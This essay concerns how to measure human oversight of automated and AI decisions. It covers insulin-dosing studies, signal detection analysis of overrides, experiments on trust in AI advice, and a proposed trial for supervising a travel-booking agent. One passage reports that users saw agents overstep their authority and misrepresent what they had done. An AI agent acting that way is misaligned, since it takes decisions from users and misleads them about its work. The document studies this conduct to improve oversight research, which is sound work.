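Counting overrides has the advantage of recording what people do. In *Glucose control in intensive care*, Amrein, Kachel and colleagues (2014) tested a system that recommended insulin doses for 40 patients in Graz and Zurich. A nurse measured and entered the patient's glucose, and the system suggested an infusion rate and a time for the next measurement. The nurse had to confirm the rate before the pump used it. Nurses overruled 59 of 3,285 recommendations (1.8%) and chose a lower dose in 54 of those cases. Some thought the suggested change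 was too large, some thought it was too small to bother with, and others simply felt uneasy.

The two hospitals had similar override rates, but their nurses' opinions of the system were very different, so override rates alone don't show how much the nurses trusted it. In Graz, 21 of the 33 nurses who answered a questionnaire (63.6%) reported "complete trust" in the system's reliability, compared with 2 of 18 (11.1%) in Zurich. Glucose control was better in Zurich, where patients spent 93% of the time in the target range, compared with 83% in Graz.

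Amrein and colleagues suspect that training explains the difference in opinion. The Graz nurses had practiced on virtual patients and already used the same make of pump. In Zurich, a study nurse operated the device during the day, so many questionnaire respondents may have made few of the decisions. The Zurich patients also started with lower glucose, so their better control doesn't prove that the system was more reliable there.

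People with diabetes change more of the doses a machine suggests. *Clinical Evaluation of a Novel CGM-Informed Bolus Calculator* (Pinsker, Church and colleagues, 2022) followed 25 people for two weeks. The typical participant took 89% of boluses exactly as calculated in the first week and 91% in the second. In the second week, the calculator also took account of whether glucose was rising or falling, and could raise a dose by up to 30% or cut it to nothing. The share of glucose readings that were low in the four hours after a bolus fell from 2.8% to 2.1%, but the acceptance rate hardly changed.

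That rate also misses people who change what they enter into the calculator. A user who wants more insulin can enter 60 grams of carbohydrate for a 40-gram meal and then accept the result unchanged. The 90% also isn't comparable with the nurses' 98%, because people choosing their own dose may have reasons to change it that a nurse may not know about, such as a planned walk. The high approval rates for coding agents are just as hard to interpret.

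### Two users of the same device

An example shows what the override rate leaves out. Suppose a device makes 1,000 decisions and 100 of them are wrong. User A overrides 60 decisions, 40 of them wrong. User B overrides 200 decisions, 80 of them wrong. Assume that overriding a wrong decision makes it right and overriding a right one makes it wrong.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 6% | 20% |
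| Wrong decisions overridden, out of 100 | 40 | 80 |
| Right decisions overridden, out of 900 | 20 | 120 |
| Right decisions in the end | 900 + 40 − 20 = 920 | 900 + 80 − 120 = 860 |
| Cost if a missed error counts 10 and a needless override 1 | 60 × 10 + 20 = 620 | 20 × 10 + 120 = 320 |

User A makes more correct decisions, but user B's mistakes do less harm overall when a missed error is ten times as bad as a needless override. Their mistakes do equal harm when a missed error is 2.5 times as bad. A's habits would suit a prosthetic hand that sometimes spills water, and B's would suit an insulin pump that sometimes causes severe low blood sugar.

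A third user who overrode 60 decisions at random would have the same override rate as A. On average, this user would fix 6 errors, overturn 54 correct decisions and end up with 852 right, which is worse than never overriding the device.

The share of overrides that turn out to be right is also misleading on its own. It is 67% for A and 40% for B, although B does better whenever errors have serious consequences.

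### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory separates two reasons why A and B differ. It assumes that each decision gives the user some impression that the device is wrong. The impression is stronger on average when the device really is wrong, but the two cases overlap. The user overrides whenever the impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, measures how far apart the two cases are, and so how well the user can tell them apart. The formulas, as given in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), are

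*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

threshold = −½ × (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))

Here *H* is the share of wrong decisions that the user overrides and *F* is the share of right ones. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. User A overrides 40% of wrong decisions and 2.2% of right ones, and B overrides 80% and 13.3%:

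A: *d′* = −0.25 + 2.01 = 1.8, threshold = 1.1

B: *d′* = 0.84 + 1.11 = 2.0, threshold = 0.1

B is slightly better at recognizing errors, but most of the difference arises because A needs much stronger evidence before stepping in. If A kept the same sensitivity but lowered that threshold until needless overrides rose to 120, A would catch about 74 errors, and the cost would fall from 620 to about 380.

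Low sensitivity and a high threshold need different remedies. Raising sensitivity takes better information or more skill, but telling the user how much harm a missed error can do may be enough to lower a threshold.

The best threshold depends on that cost. If a missed error is *k* times as bad as a needless override, the user should step in whenever the chance that the device is wrong is greater than

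1 / (1 + *k*)

With *k* = 1, that means stepping in when an error is more likely than not, but with *k* = 10, the threshold falls to about a 9% chance of error. A well-calibrated user will then often override decisions that were probably right. The nurses' overrides fit this pattern. Too much insulin is usually the more urgent danger, so a small doubt can justify a lower dose but not a higher one. However, the overrides would look the same if the algorithm tended to recommend too much insulin.

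The formulas assume that impressions are equally spread out in both cases, and they give precise estimates only when the user sees many errors. If a user sees five errors and catches three, the true catch rate could be from about 15% to 95%.

### Was the override right?

To fill in a table like the one for A and B, researchers need to know what would have happened without each override. They can estimate this by restoring the situation as it was, letting the device carry out its original decision, and comparing the results.

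A case in the intensive-care study shows both the value and the limits of this. A patient's glucose was 6.5 mmol/L, and the system advised continuing the same insulin rate and measuring again in four hours. After 90 minutes an uneasy nurse measured anyway and got 4.5, but didn't enter the reading or change the rate. At four hours glucose was 2.1, the only severe low in the study. Amrein and colleagues think the system would almost certainly have advised stopping the insulin if it had received the 4.5. Anyone with a copy of the algorithm could check that, but they couldn't check how low the patient's glucose would have gone if the insulin had been stopped.

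Nobody overruled the machine here, so the case is presumably among the 98% of recommendations that nurses accepted. Researchers who replay only the overrides will never find such misses, so they also have to examine a sample of the decisions that users did not override.

How well a replay works depends on the device. Replaying an insulin dose requires a model of the patient's body, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that some of their simulated patients responded to extra insulin in the wrong direction. Researchers can play the same restaurant recording through two cochlear implant programs, but the recording doesn't show which voice the listener wanted to hear.

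To test whether a user's intervention prevented an error, researchers can copy an AI agent's files and browser session at the moment the user stepped in and let the copy continue without the user. The agent might have caught the mistake without help. *When to Intervene?* (2026) presents 1,259 recorded agent runs with 1,403 errors and notes whether the agent recognized and recovered from each one. An agent may act differently each time, so one replay isn't enough. If 20 copies continue from the same point and 14 book the wrong hotel, the user probably prevented an error.

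Replays can't capture what only the user knew. A booking may meet every written instruction and still be wrong because the traveler had a bad stay at that hotel last year. Researchers would have to ask the user for the reason soon after the override, because seeing the result can change how the user remembers it.

A good override can also have a bad result. If a nurse lowers the dose whenever there is a 10% risk of a dangerous low, the change will be unnecessary nine times out of ten, but the policy may still be the best one. Researchers should therefore judge a user's overrides as a group, weighing the harm from unnecessary overrides against the harm from missed ones.

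### Experiments with AI advice

Several recent experiments have measured how well people tell good AI advice from bad. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets containing 41,809 choices on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its advice 34% of the time when the AI was correct and rejected it 80% of the time when the AI was wrong.

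These people rejected four-fifths of the wrong advice, but they also rejected two-thirds of the correct advice. By the formula above, their sensitivity was only about 0.4. They were right in roughly 52% of the disagreements, and would have been right in about 62% if they had always followed the AI.

Berger and colleagues propose having a person and the AI each decide without seeing the other's answer, with a second person deciding if they disagree, so that nobody has to judge advice. This was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people advice, but it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

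In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each, first alone and then with an AI system's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Because the physicians had first answered alone, the researchers could count how often those who were wrong adopted correct advice and how often those who were right resisted wrong advice.

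| Did the physician think a cited source supported the AI's answer? | Adopted correct advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 76.9% | 34.8% |
| No | 34.0% | 92.0% |
| All cases | 64.3% | 64.6% |

The averages look balanced, but they combine two opposite patterns. Physicians accepted most advice, good or bad, when a source seemed to support the answer, and rejected most of it otherwise. In signal detection terms, apparent support mainly raised their threshold for rejecting advice. Relying on this cue was sensible, since the AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw support and 65.8% of the others. But physicians had trouble rejecting wrong advice when its sources seemed convincing. That finding comes from only 23 cases, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the support at random.

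People can learn how reliable an adviser is if they find out when it was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which participants answered 30 tricky reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually an AI. In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded participants in the fifth.

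| | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants saw the correct answer after each conversation | 67% persuaded | 21% persuaded |
| Participants did not see it | 38% persuaded | 48% persuaded |

Without feedback, the assistant with a perfect record had no advantage over the bad one, and the ten-point difference in the bad one's favor wasn't statistically reliable. People working alone got about half the questions right, so they had little basis for judging the advice. Jones and colleagues also found that reliance tended to start high and fall after errors, instead of building up gradually. Insulin pump users are closer to the first row of the table, since the sensor keeps showing them results. Someone whose agent books a needlessly expensive flight may get no such feedback, which is closer to the second row.

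*Learning to Trust* (2026) describes an experiment that isolates what people learn about the machine. For about nine minutes, 200 people watched moving dots and saw an AI's guess about which color was more common, along with its stated confidence. The two colors were always equally common, so participants could predict whether the AI would be counted as correct only by learning how its confidence related to its errors. For one group, the AI was wrong more often when it was more confident. An experiment this short can show whether people learn such a pattern, but not whether they still use it after three months.

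### Experiments with agents

Studies of agents have used longer tasks but have rarely lasted more than one session. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people supervised an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, including booking a flight and making a credit card payment. Plans that merely looked plausible easily misled people into trusting the agent.

The programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues is more useful for choosing measures, because they recorded many at once. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden errors in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. Their average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5. In the first round, confidence was almost as high for errors they missed (4.12) as for errors they fixed (4.30).

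People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, at 4.14 for errors they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. These ratings were useful only for comparisons within the same person, since some people rate themselves as thorough whatever they do. Heart rate and eye movements didn't reliably distinguish fixed errors from missed ones. Attention measures such as the detection-response task might not either, since a person can attend closely to the wrong thing.

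Counting checks would also have been misleading. Participants checked beyond the required test in 65 of 71 tasks, but they produced evidence that could reveal the error in only 35, and in five of those they didn't recognize the error. One program ignored refunds when adding up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example might not have exposed that, but testing one charge with an equal refund would have.

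The share of errors fixed also varied by task, from 8% in one to 75% in another. *CRiDiT* (2026) shows a similar spread in a test system that classifies each step of a session as over-trust, under-trust or well-calibrated trust. Non-experts working on financial decisions over-trusted the AI on 20 of 27 steps and were never well calibrated. Experts on legal questions were well calibrated on 16 of 32 steps and under-trusted the AI more often than they over-trusted it. The scoring rule affects these counts because it starts every session in under-trust.

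It is hard to decide what counts as an error in these experiments too. In the first study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 12 people used a web agent for tasks such as working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts at that task ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant noticed an error and decided it was acceptable. An evaluator who counted that as a failure of oversight would be measuring the difference between their own standards and the participant's.

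### A trial for an AI agent

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls for long-term studies of whether users' trust approaches an agent's real reliability. The evidence so far suggests how to design one. The participants would need to make many similar decisions, so office staff who book travel for colleagues would be a better choice than people who take four trips a year. Suppose 200 of them each book ten flights and ten hotels a week for 14 weeks:

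| Weeks | What happens | What researchers learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Everyone books by hand | Each person's own error rate |
| 3–7 | The agent books, with planted errors in 2% of flights and 10% of hotels | Whether people learn to check hotels more |
| 8–12 | For half the group, chosen at random, the two rates swap | How soon they start checking flights instead |
| 13–14 | Everyone books by hand again | Whether their own skill has declined |

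Earlier laboratory studies also changed reliability partway through. In one that Wischnewski and colleagues describe, the system's reliability fell from 100% to 80% for one group, rose from 60% to 80% for another, and stayed at 80% for a third. Swapping the error rates between flights and hotels is a harder test because the overall error rate stays at 6%. A calibrated user should act differently after the swap, even though their overall trust rating need not change.

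Someone who checks every hotel and no flights, and whose checks always reveal the error, would catch five of the six planted errors in weeks 3 to 7. After the swap, the same person with the same habits would catch one of six. Their overrides would fall from five to one, and an evaluator who counted only overrides could mistake this for growing trust in a better agent.

Users couldn't notice the swap immediately. After two weeks at the new rate, a person would have had, on average, two bad flights in 20. At the old rate of 2%, two or more would occur only about 6% of the time, so a person who knew about both failures would have reasonable grounds to suspect a change. Because feedback made such a difference in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, half the participants should get a weekly list of the errors they missed. Comparing the two halves would show how much of any miscalibration comes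 from never learning the results.

The trial should plant several known kinds of error. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), users reported that agents overstepped their authority, misrepresented what they had done or used up resources without making progress. The 73 experienced users who rated such failures considered the most severe ones the hardest to notice, so a trial that planted only obvious errors would make oversight look better than it is. The agent could buy an upgrade nobody had approved, or describe a ticket as refundable when the airline's confirmation lists it as nonrefundable. The trial also needs correct bookings that look odd, such as a distant hotel the traveler had asked for, to measure needless overrides properly.

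With four groups of 50 people, each group would see about 300 planted errors in five weeks. That is enough to estimate the share a group catches to within about six percentage points, or somewhat less precisely because results from the same person tend to be similar. Each person would see only about six errors, which is too few to calculate individual sensitivity. Researchers could also ask participants how likely a booking is to be right, but only for about one booking in ten, so that the question doesn't become a reminder to check.

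Participants would have to agree in advance to deliberate errors, and the software would have to stop the faulty bookings before anyone paid. Both conditions make the trial less realistic. One programmer in Dissanayake and colleagues' study began to suspect "a trap" after seeing the first results and checked more carefully from then on. Such suspicion would probably fade over several weeks. Researchers could test this by finding the agent's unplanned errors and comparing how often people caught those with how often they caught the deliberate ones.

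The last two weeks address whether people's independent judgment declines over months. Most studies can't show this because they measure accuracy and reliance right after people use an AI, according to *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026). Adding 50 people who book by hand throughout would show how much skill changes without an agent. The researchers should also report results day by day. As with the adults who went back to ordinary insulin pumps, errors that disappear within a few days would suggest a lost habit, and errors that persist through the second week would suggest a lost skill.
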